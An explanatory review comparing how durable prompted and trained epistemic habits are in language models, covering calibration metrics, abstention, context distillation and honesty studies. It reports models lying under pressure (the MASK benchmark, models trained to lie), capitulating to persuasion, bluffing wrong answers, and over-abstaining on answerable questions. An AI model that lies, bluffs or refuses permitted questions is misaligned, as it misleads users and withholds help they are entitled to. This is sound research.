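# How long prompted and trained epistemic discipline last in language models

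## What is being compared and how durability is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Most people encounter these models as assistants, exchanging messages with them in conversations that can run to hundreds of turns. The replies read equally well whether they are right or wrong, so a reader who cannot check an answer depends on the model to indicate how reliable it is, and often the model gives no indication. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as headline, date and publisher. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined a question.

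Epistemic discipline means the habits that keep a model's statements in line with its evidence. A disciplined model states how confident it is, abstains when it has no basis for an answer, and keeps a correct answer when the user objects without new evidence. Giving way in that case is called capitulation. The model may also follow set steps, such as checking a question's premises before answering. Developers can produce any of these habits by adding an instruction to the model's input (a prompted habit) or by training the model further (a trained habit).

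### One assistant, built twice

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers nurses' questions about drugs and gives a probability after every answer. It builds the assistant twice from the same model.

In the prompted version, a developer writes a system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and that the model should follow throughout. It includes the line "After each answer, give the probability that it is correct." This doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model processes the line again for every reply, together with the conversation so far, and the habit ends if the line is deleted. The habit can also weaken while the line is still there, as the conversation grows, which researchers call instruction drift. Instructions that a user gives in the chat can be removed entirely. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025),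 the company's description of how its models should behave, a ChatGPT conversation can grow longer than the model can process, and the software then shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts.

The trained version needs no such line. The company fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains an existing model further. It can do this on examples: answers with a suitable confidence already attached, which the model learns to imitate. Or it can use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give one such rule:

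score = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A correct answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 50% scores −0.25. The model scores best on average by stating the true chance that it is right, so bluffing lowers its average score.

Models begin this kind of reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before any such reinforcement learning and found stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Confidence was also concentrated at high values among the wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model already produces occasionally, and in their experiments this concentration persisted through training.

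Researchers have studied prompting much more than training. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 publications on stated confidence and found that 78% obtained it by prompting, 14% by fine-tuning on examples, and only a few by reinforcement learning.

Both versions of the assistant then face conditions that could weaken the habit. The conversation becomes long. A doctor insists, without giving a reason, that a correct answer is wrong. Somebody types "just the number, no caveats", which conflicts with the system prompt. Questions come in about a speciality that the training examples didn't cover (researchers call a test on such material out-of-distribution). Later, the company drops the system prompt or trains the model again for another purpose. Durability is how much of a habit's initial effect remains after a stated change of this sort, and it can differ from one change to another. A habit might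 last through two hundred turns of polite questions but fail at the first objection.

Removing the prompt ends a prompted habit by definition, so testing removal is informative only for the trained version. Later training threatens both, since it can overwrite a trained habit and can also change how well the model follows the instructions that a prompted habit depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports apparent overwriting of a trained habit in Tülu 3, a model series whose developers published the intermediate versions. Abstention mostly improved over two stages of training, first on examples and then on human preferences, but fell after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct output.

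### Measuring stated confidence

Stated confidence, or verbalized confidence in most papers, is calibrated when it agrees with the share of answers that are correct. Of all the answers to which the assistant attaches 80%, about 80% should be right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

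ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is the calculation for 100 invented answers from the drug assistant.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap (points) | Weighted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 | 5 |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20 | 4 |

The weighted gaps add up to 15 points, an ECE of 0.15. This assistant is overconfident in every group. Its confidence scores are still useful, because answers marked 90% are right far more often than answers marked 50%.

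An assistant that gives the same 100 answers but attaches 61% confidence to each has an ECE of zero, because 61 of them are correct. It will still report 61% at turn 500, under any amount of pressure, but its confidence will never show a nurse which answers to check. The Brier score and AUROC both show this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.222 for the overconfident assistant and 0.238 for the constant one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.72 for the overconfident assistant and 0.5, or chance level, for the constant one.

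Real training can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B with the scoring rule above, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar reason not to compare methods by ECE alone. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.036 and a consensus measure based on the model's behaviour had an ECE of 0.043, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Yet the consensus measure was more than twice as good at separating more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

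ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the groups. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that papers rarely justify this choice. An ECE of 0.10 in one study and 0.14 in another therefore doesn't show that the first habit is better.

### Measuring abstention

Abstention is declining to answer a question because the information given or known is not enough to answer it. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight.

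Researchers define abstention differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that answers only part of the question. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey by Bingbing Wen and colleagues, treats abstention as a spectrum, the middle of which includes replies with an "I don't know" followed by a guess. Given the same responses, a study that counts such replies as abstentions will report a higher abstention rate than one that does not.

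Any definition of durability needs at least two rates. The abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines. The false abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines, which *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the over-abstention rate. Suppose the drug assistant receives 40 questions with a missing fact and 60 complete ones, and declines 30 of the 40 and 3 of the 60. Its abstention rate is 75% and its false abstention rate is 5%. An assistant that replies "ask a pharmacist" to everything scores 100% on both. Objections, new subjects and long conversations won't change its reply. Judged by the abstention rate alone, its habit is therefore as durable as possible, even though the assistant is useless. A model that hedges every sentence has a milder form of the same defect. When a model could have answered correctly,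 both habits fall short of the best outcome in OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, which ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Persistence is therefore only worth measuring alongside evidence that the habit still depends on what the model knows or has been shown. For abstention, that means measuring both rates at every stage of the test. For confidence, it means measuring AUROC or the Brier score as well as ECE.

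### Strength and durability

The more durable habit can still be the weaker one after fifty turns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompted assistant attaches a probability to 90% of its answers on turn 1 and 60% on turn 50, while the trained one does so for 50% on both turns. The trained habit is more durable because it has lost nothing, whereas the prompted habit has lost a third of its level. But the prompted assistant is still ahead at turn 50, so a hospital whose conversations end there should prefer it. If the decline continued at the same pace, the two would meet around turn 66, and the trained assistant would be better only in longer conversations.

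The calculation so far leaves out what the model would have done anyway. A habit's effect is its level minus the level in an untreated copy of the model. If the untreated copy gives a probability in 20% of its answers throughout, the prompted effect falls from 70 points to 40, keeping 57% of its size, while the trained effect stays at 30 points. But if the untreated copy rises from 20% on turn 1 to 40% on turn 50, perhaps because the nurses keep asking how sure it is, the prompted effect falls from 70 points to 20 and the trained effect from 30 to 10, keeping 29% and 33% of their size. The two effects are then almost equally durable, even though the assistants' own figures are the same in both cases.

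Confidence should also be measured turn by turn. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compute expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each turn, a measure they call ECE@T. They asked a model a question, then sent a message designed to talk it out of its answer. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence rose from 22% to 42% on trivia questions, while Gemma 2 9B's went from 48.1% to 47.4% on another question set, Natural Questions. Gemma's confidence was so far off at the start that persuasion did no further harm, so its nearly unchanged ECE should not be mistaken for robustness.

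### Why the two methods overlap

A prompt works only because somebody trained the model to follow prompts. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had learned to predict the next word of internet text and little else. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang. In January 2022, OpenAI described how it had people write example answers and rank the model's outputs, then used reinforcement learning on those rankings. The resulting model, InstructGPT, answered the request. Measuring how long a model follows a system prompt therefore partly measures this earlier training, which in current models may include an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions prevail in a conflict.

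Trained discipline also depends on context, because a trained model always runs in some context. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied only the persona (the character the model speaks as) and its relation to the listener. In one setting the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, and in another a suspect under interrogation. Calibration varied drastically between settings. A trained habit that holds up when the model is tested with no added context may do worse in an application whose system prompt tells the model to sound reassuring.

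The untreated copy already has habits from its training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the ordinary training that turns a raw model into an assistant tends to damage calibration while improving accuracy. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI's models should also express doubt in everyday language and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In a model trained to the 2025 wording, the drug assistant's system prompt works against a trained default. When the prompt's effect fades, the assistant would probably go back to "I think" and "it might be", and a test that counts only percentages would score that as a complete loss of discipline.

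### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test starts with three versions of the same model: untreated, prompted and trained. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) compares these versions of the reasoning model Qwen3-4B. The prompted version received a two-sentence instruction to abstain when a question is unanswerable, and the trained version was briefly trained to behave as if it had that instruction (a form of context distillation). The untreated model handled 47.0% of unanswerable questions correctly, the prompted one 74.8% and the trained one 86.1%. Their rates of false abstention, or declining to answer answerable questions, were 0.0%, 0.6% and 3.2%, so some of the trained version's lead came from a greater tendency to refuse. Each version was tested in a single pass, with no long conversation and no objections from a user. The figures therefore compare how strong the habits are at the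 outset but don't show how long either would last.

A test of durability has to put all three versions under the same pressure, with objections worded the same way and raised on the same turns. It also has to judge them on the same habit. A prompt that asks for percentages and a training run that rewards "I don't know" both encourage honesty about uncertainty, but they instill different habits. If one lasts longer, the reason may be the habit itself rather than whether it was prompted or trained.

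Matching initial strength is the hardest part of the comparison. A habit that starts at 90% can drop further than one that starts at 50%, and the weaker habit may show up only on easy cases, where it is unlikely to fade. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, work through this problem for abstention. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right; another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Counted over all questions, the first gives wrong answers 0.05% of the time and the second 8%, but these rates don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of, and even withholding answers at random lowers the rate of wrong ones. They therefore compare methods only where the methods answer the same share of questions.

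They compared a model trained by reinforcement learning to abstain with the original model plus an outside filter that withheld its least confident answers. With a good filter, the two were almost equally accurate in what they withheld. The original model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions the trained model abstained on and 84.6% of those the filter withheld. The trained model still made fewer errors, because the training had made it better at answering. A durability test could mislead in the same way. If training also improves the assistant's knowledge of drugs, the assistant may hold its answers under pressure because fewer of them are wrong, without having become any steadier.

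To start the prompted and trained versions at the same level, experimenters may have to adjust the prompt rather than the training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the share of questions their trained model answered barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Rewording an instruction takes less work than retraining, but it may not produce a match either. If no match is possible, reporting each version's level before and after the stress, along with the untreated copy's level at both points, still lets readers see whether a habit lasted or only started high.

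## Direct comparisons of prompted and trained abstention, confidence and honesty

Few studies use both prompting and training to give the same model the same epistemic habit, and the longest interaction in any of them is a text game of up to five rounds. Two of the comparisons, both about honesty, put the model under pressure to say something false. The others measure only how strong the habit is at the outset and whether it carries over to unfamiliar questions. These studies can show which method produces the stronger habit and, in part, how well each method's habit carries over to a new subject, but they don't show what happens to the habit by turn 50 of a conversation.

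### Copying an instruction into the weights

Li and Gu used context distillation to train their abstaining model to imitate the prompted one. The technique starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher always has the instruction about abstaining in its context, and its weights never change. The student receives only the question.

In each round of training the student writes an answer. The teacher then goes through that same answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes, at each position, how probable every possible next token would be given the instruction. The training software adjusts the student's weights so that the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's. It reduces this quantity:

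loss = average over the student's answers of (1/T) × (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T)

D_t = sum over all tokens v of p(v | x, y_<t) × log [ p(v | x, y_<t) ÷ q(v | c, x, y_<t) ]

x is the question, c is the instruction, y is the student's answer, which is T tokens long, and y_<t is the part before position t. p is the student's probability for token v, and q is the teacher's. D_t is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is zero when they agree. Dividing by T stops long, circular answers from outweighing short ones.

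This is the "reverse" form of the divergence, in which the student's probabilities weight the sum. It penalises the student most for tokens to which it assigns a high probability and the teacher a low one. In an invented example, a question omits a price. The student has an 80% chance of assuming one and a 20% chance of pointing out the omission, while the teacher's chances are 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.53. If the student shifts to 40% and 60%, the divergence falls to 0.02. Where the instruction makes no difference, as in the middle of a routine calculation, the divergence is near zero and the student learns almost nothing.

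Training the student doesn't require correct answers or labels showing which questions are answerable. But the student can learn only the behavior that the instruction already produces in the teacher, so it learns nothing useful from a model that ignores the instruction.

### Abstention at three model sizes

Li and Gu used a single question in their main training run. In it, the price of a call drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes, and the student is asked the cost of a 36-minute call but is not told the initial rate. The student answered this question 32 times in each of ten rounds. Li and Gu then tested the trained student on 744 other questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science, 404 of them unanswerable. For comparison, they also trained students on about 1,100 problems, some answerable and some not.

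| Qwen3 model | Version | All correct (%) | Answerable correct (%) | Unanswerable correct (%) | False abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Untreated | 67.7 | 84.7 | 53.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.7B | Prompted | 75.5 | 82.6 | 69.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.7B | Trained, one question | 73.1 | 83.8 | 64.1 | 0.3 |
| 1.7B | Trained, mixed set | 75.4 | 85.3 | 67.1 | 0.3 |
| 4B | Untreated | 66.9 | 90.6 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
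| 4B | Prompted | 81.9 | 90.3 | 74.8 | 0.6 |
| 4B | Trained, one question | 86.6 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 3.2 |
| 4B | Trained, mixed set | 82.8 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 0.9 |
| 8B | Untreated | 68.0 | 92.1 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| 8B | Prompted | 83.9 | 90.0 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| 8B | Trained, one question | 87.4 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 2.6 |
| 8B | Trained, mixed set | 84.7 | 91.5 | 79.0 | 0.3 |

The students trained on the mixed set scored within a point of the prompted model at every size. Distillation on ordinary data therefore reproduced the prompted habit closely but did not improve on it. The trained habit still has a practical advantage, because it doesn't depend on a prompt that someone could delete from the context.

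At the two larger sizes, training on the payphone question alone led to more correct responses to unanswerable questions than the prompt did. The trained 4B model handled 46 more of these correctly than the prompted one, but 11 fewer answerable questions. That is a net gain of 35 on a test where 54% of the questions are unanswerable, but most users probably ask such questions less often. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, the prompted 4B model would give more correct responses overall wherever fewer than about 22% of questions were unanswerable. For the 8B model, the break-even point is about 11%.

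At 1.7B, the student trained on one question reached 80.4% after four rounds, above the prompted model's 75.5%, but fell to 73.1% by the tenth. Li and Gu attribute the fall to growing caution. They also report that extended training on one question gradually raises false abstention in the larger models on hard science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge can look like a gap in the question. Continuing the same training can therefore make trained abstention worse, and Li and Gu do not yet have a method for deciding when to stop that works without labelled answers.

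The choice of training question matters too. Li and Gu tried seven unanswerable problems from their pool on the 4B model, one at a time. Four produced a student that beat the prompt's 81.9%, two of them by less than a percentage point. The payphone question gave the best result, 86.6%. Two others left the student at 68.4% and 66.7%, hardly different from the untreated model. So training beat prompting in the headline run, but the method doesn't do so reliably. Training on 672 unanswerable problems looks like a safer choice, since it reached 86.0% with a false abstention rate of 1.2%.

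The controls are good evidence that the student learned to abstain because information was missing. When Li and Gu trained on a version of the payphone question with the missing rate restored, accuracy was 66.1%, about the same as without training. Five short training questions without mathematics, such as one asking which item comes first under an undisclosed ordering, produced an average accuracy of 80.7%. Training on the original payphone question also carried over to very different subjects, with the 4B model abstaining on 72.5% of unanswerable graduate-level science questions, nearly three times its original rate.

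One reason so little training suffices is that the model could already spot the problem with unanswerable questions. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the untreated 4B model's working explicitly identified the problem in 316 of the 404 unanswerable cases. It still answered in 42.7% of those cases. After training, this share was 4.5%. Li and Gu also fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. It worked equally well before and after training, with an AUROC of about 0.96. Both the instruction and the training seem to get the model to act on a judgement it was already making. Neither would help much with a false belief when the model has no internal sign of doubt about it.

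### Putting the instruction back

A company that has trained a habit into its assistant may well keep the old instruction in the system prompt as a backup, and customers may add similar instructions. Li and Gu did not test this combination, but there are experiments with other kinds of prompt.

They build on a method from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which minimises the same reverse divergence between a frozen teacher with a system prompt and a student without one. One prompt helps a model answer multiple-choice medical questions and the other helps it recognise harmful content. Both prompts aim at accuracy, so the results are only indirect evidence about epistemic discipline. In all six pairings of three models and two prompts, the trained student scored higher than the prompted model. On the medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored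 59.4% without the prompt, 66.4% with it and 76.3% after training.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, repeated the medical and harmful-content experiments with four models and then gave the students their prompts back. Three of the models appear in both studies. These are their scores on the medical questions:

| Model | Study | Untreated (%) | Prompted (%) | Trained (%) | Trained, prompt restored (%) |
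|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ye and colleagues | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ye and colleagues | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ye and colleagues | 46.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wang, Chen and colleagues | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 |

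The two studies' results differ on whether prompting or training is stronger. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried eight settings, including the harmful-content task, and the prompted model beat the trained student without its prompt in seven of them. Their prompted models scored seven to nine points higher on the medical questions than Ye and colleagues' did, while their trained models scored about the same or slightly lower. The most likely explanation is that their prompts were better, since they used software to optimise one for each model. A comparison of prompting with training therefore depends heavily on how much work went into the prompt.

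There are also reasons to discount the trained scores in Ye and colleagues. The student practises on questions from the same collection as the test, while the prompted model does not. In the mathematics and game experiments, Ye and colleagues kept the saved version of the student that scored highest on the test, which inflates the trained score. Wang, Chen and colleagues instead averaged the last three saved versions.

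Restoring the prompt often made the trained model perform worse. The trained Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the medical questions fell from 74.8% to 65.3%, below that of the untrained model with the same prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues define "harm" as the share of questions the student gets right without the prompt but wrong with it, out of all those it gets right without the prompt. Harm was 15.7% on the medical questions and reached 41.2% in a game about crossing a frozen lake, where the student's win rate fell from 63.8% to 52.6%. Eight of the 14 settings showed both a drop in accuracy and a high rate of harm.

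Part of that harm is probably noise. In the games and the mathematics tests, the models chose tokens partly at random, so the same student could get a question right once and wrong the next time with the same context. The smaller mathematics model had 15.9% harm even though its accuracy was almost identical with and without the prompt. The medical and harmful-content tests avoid this problem because the models always took the most probable token.

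Why would a student do worse with the text it learned from? The training objective scores only the student's answers without the prompt. Nothing in it controls what the student does when the prompt is present, and the weights have changed since the model last used it. Wang, Chen and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

new loss = distillation loss + β × KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | c, x) )

The extra term pulls the student's answer with the instruction c towards its answer without c, which is treated as fixed. The weight β was 0.5 in most settings. The term also limits the prompt's effect, because the average change in the probability of a correct answer cannot exceed the square root of half the average divergence. At a divergence of 0.02, for example, the limit is ten percentage points.

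The added term reduced harm in 12 of the 14 settings, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. The trained Llama 3.2 3B now scored 74.7% without its prompt and 75.3% with it. But the added term can also remove a benefit. In one version of the frozen lake game, the ordinary student still gained from its instructions and won 86.5% of games with them, compared with 70.1% when the term was added. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not recur.

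The drug assistant's trained habit might therefore hold up well on its own but weaken when a hospital adds a prompt line asking for the same behavior. Nobody has tested this for abstention or stated confidence. Wang, Chen and colleagues found more harm in larger student models, which also wrote longer answers. They suggest that small differences accumulate as an answer grows. If so, long conversations could make the problem worse.

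Training can also affect subjects it was not meant to change, whereas a prompt affects only the conversations that include it. Ye and colleagues found that a student trained on the harmful-content prompt kept its medical accuracy, and scored about four points higher on it than a student trained on the teacher's answers instead of its own. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, when trained on the medical prompt, became substantially worse at recognising harmful content as training went on. They used different models than Ye and colleagues, trained for twice as many steps and tested transfer in the opposite direction, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

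### Stated confidence

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, by Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), compares prompted confidence with confidence improved by reinforcement learning, and tests different prompts. With the simplest prompt, the model gives an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1. With another, it gives a verbalized probability distribution, listing several possible answers with probabilities that sum to 1. For open-ended questions, the list must include "None of the above". The answer with the highest probability is the model's final answer.

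Asking for a distribution changes how the model reasons. In one example, a multiple-choice question about advertising rules, a model asked for a single number gave its chosen option 0.98. When asked for a distribution, it chose the same option but gave it 0.60, because it had to leave some probability for the alternatives.

Wang, Ma and Liu trained the models with the scoring rule from the previous section. A distribution that doesn't add up to 1 receives a score of −1. The trained models still receive the prompt when they answer, so the study compares a prompt alone with a prompt plus training. It can't show whether the models would state their confidence without being asked.

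They trained separate versions of Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They then tested each version on the dataset it was trained on and on others. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Test questions | Used in training? | One number, prompted | One number, trained | Distribution, prompted | Distribution, trained |
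|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Yes | 0.632 | 0.156 | 0.336 | 0.147 |
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnosis) | No | 0.585 | 0.421 | 0.330 | 0.230 |
| MedQA | Yes | 0.238 | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.141 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | No | 0.250 | 0.214 | 0.174 | 0.159 |
| MedXpertQA (harder medicine) | No | 0.789 | 0.646 | 0.395 | 0.384 |

Training improved every score, and the trained model asked for a distribution did best on every collection. The model trained to give one number beat the untrained model asked for a distribution on the two collections used in training, but lost to it on all three new ones. A developer who can't predict what users will ask might gain more from asking for a distribution than from training a model to give one number.

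Training also helped less on data the model had not been trained on. Training on HotpotQA lowered the single-number Brier score by 0.476 on HotpotQA and by 0.164 on diagnosis, about a third as much. It lowered the distribution's Brier score by 0.189 and 0.100, so the gain on diagnosis was about half as large. These ratios are rough measures of durability because the collections differ in difficulty. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. A model trained to give distributions on diagnosis cases scored 0.279 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.336 for the prompt alone and 0.147 for the model trained on HotpotQA. On MMLU-Pro, however, the training on medical questions improved the distribution's Brier score in 13 of 14 subject areas, including law and history.

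Some of the improvement on new material came from the model lowering its confidence overall. On diagnosis, training cut the distribution's calibration error (ECE) from 0.340 to 0.156, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.648 to 0.644. The model's confidence became more realistic, but it got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. With the single-number prompt, training improved ECE on MMLU-Pro but reduced AUROC from 0.764 to 0.668.

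The distribution prompt can help with one kind of task and hurt with another. On olympiad problems, which mostly require working step by step to one result, listing alternatives made the untrained model worse. Its accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 73.4% when it gave one number, and its Brier score was 0.298, compared with 0.240. After training on other mathematics problems, the distribution version recovered to an accuracy of 74.0% and a Brier score of 0.201.

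### Honesty under pressure

Honesty needs a different kind of test, because a model can be wrong without being dishonest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts what the model says without pressure to answer falsely. Each of the 1,500 cases starts with a pressure prompt that sets a task a false statement would serve, for instance by giving the model a role with something to hide. Ren and colleagues then ask neutral questions to establish the model's belief. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie.

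They tried to raise this score by prompting and by training, on two sizes of Llama 2. For prompting, they added an instruction at the top of the system prompt asking for an "honest and truthful" response. This instruction competed with those already in the system prompt.

The trained version used low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which works on the model's internal activity. Ren and colleagues ran the same text through the model with an honest prompt and with a dishonest one, and recorded the difference in activity at certain layers. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's normal activity to produce a target:

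target = A(x) + α × [A(x with honest prompt) − A(x with dishonest prompt)]

A(x) is the activity that text x produces at a given layer, and α sets the strength of the push. They then trained adapters, small sets of added weights, until the model's activity came close to the target without an honesty prompt. As with context distillation, the training target comes from a prompt.

The prompt raised honesty by 12.2 points on Llama 2 7B and 8.8 on the 13B model, while LoRRA raised it by 6.6 and 13.1. The prompt did better on the smaller model and LoRRA on the larger, so these results give no general reason to prefer either. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models follow system prompts much more reliably, which could change the result. The score also doesn't penalise evasion, so a model that learns to dodge the question looks more honest, just as a model that refuses everything looks good at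 abstention. The pressure was part of the initial set-up, and neither method was tested against a user who kept insisting.

A larger comparison came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in November 2025. Its researchers tested methods for increasing honesty on 32 models that were dishonest in various ways, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research. In some settings, the pressure to be dishonest came from the context. In others, earlier training had taught the model to lie about a particular fact, so an honesty method had to overcome what the model had already learned.

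The most successful method was fine-tuning on honest responses to prompts that encourage deception, using examples unrelated to the tests. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary on an educational site, this raised average honesty across five settings from 27% to 65%. In another arm of the study, training models to admit their own deceptions when asked raised it from 27% to 52%. These results show that trained honesty can carry over to unfamiliar lies, even in a model that has learned to tell them. But because both gains are relative to models with no honesty treatment, they don't measure the advantage of training over an instruction to be honest.

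The researchers also combined the two methods. They tried to teach models to make only honest statements in one marked section of their output. None of these attempts beat general honesty training, which made the model more honest overall, followed by a prompt at test time asking it to use such a section.

Prompting did well on a related task, detecting lies after they were told. In the Anthropic study, models that had learned to lie could still identify their own lies when asked about them separately, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies that open-source models had produced. On kinds of lie not in the training data, the trained detectors barely beat prompted ones, and larger models with only a prompt often beat the trained detectors. Although detecting lies is different from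 not telling them, the result suggests that training can lose most of its advantage when the material changes.

Qwen3 models give false or evasive answers on subjects that the Chinese state censors, although no researcher taught them to. Casademunt and colleagues used these subjects to test honesty methods. Honesty training and few-shot prompts, which place several example exchanges before the question, both made the answers more truthful. Both methods can therefore bring out knowledge that earlier training has suppressed.

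A later experiment makes the trained result harder to interpret. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a LessWrong forum post, describes training some models on examples with true final answers and others on examples with false ones. The resulting models then answered Casademunt and colleagues' 90 censorship questions. Four of the trained versions used the official Chinese framing about 14 points less often than the model without this training, but the scores for official framing and for deflection were identical whether the training answers had been true or false. The improvement in that experiment therefore can't have come from learning to tell the truth. Further training of almost any kind may have weakened the censorship. A fair test of honesty training against an honesty prompt therefore also needs a version of the model trained on false answers to the same questions.

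## Direct comparisons of prompted and trained personas

Researchers who study personas give a model a character, by a prompt or by training, then tell it to stop playing a role and check whether the character is still there. In the abstention and confidence experiments, nobody asked the model to drop its habit. Few studies of uncertainty include such a test, although users of the drug assistant make a similar request whenever they type "just the number, no caveats".

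A persona is only a rough stand-in for an epistemic habit. A model should abstain only when it doesn't know the answer, whereas a sarcastic model is supposed to be sarcastic all the time. Persona tests therefore have no equivalent of the false abstention rate, and a model scores highest by showing the trait indiscriminately. It is also fine for a model to drop its sarcasm when a user asks, but not to start bluffing on request.

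A model can also keep its persona while backing away from the persona's claims. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned to speak as Charles Darwin. The researchers had the model assert that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", a theory that physicists later abandoned, and then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagree. The model replied, still in Darwin's voice, that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This reply would pass a test of persona but fail a test of whether the model holds to its claims. The retreat may have been in character, because the prompt used to write the training answers described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty.

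### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt 11 personas. Most are manners, such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful. Others are closer to values. One flatters the user and always agrees, one tells hard truths, and one hides harmful advice behind a helpful tone. Each persona starts from a "constitution" of about ten handwritten first-person statements.

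The training has two stages. In the first, distillation, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers questions with the constitution in its system prompt, and the small model answers the same questions without it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, then makes the small model more likely to answer as the larger one did. In the second stage, introspection, the small model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as diary entries and biographies, and has 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tune it on these texts and conversations.

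To test the personas, they gave each model 500 ordinary prompts, repeated eight times with a different added instruction to drop the role. The prompted version had the constitution in its system prompt. A further version used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity while it writes. A classifier then read each response and guessed which of the 11 personas had produced it. Its score was F1:

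F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

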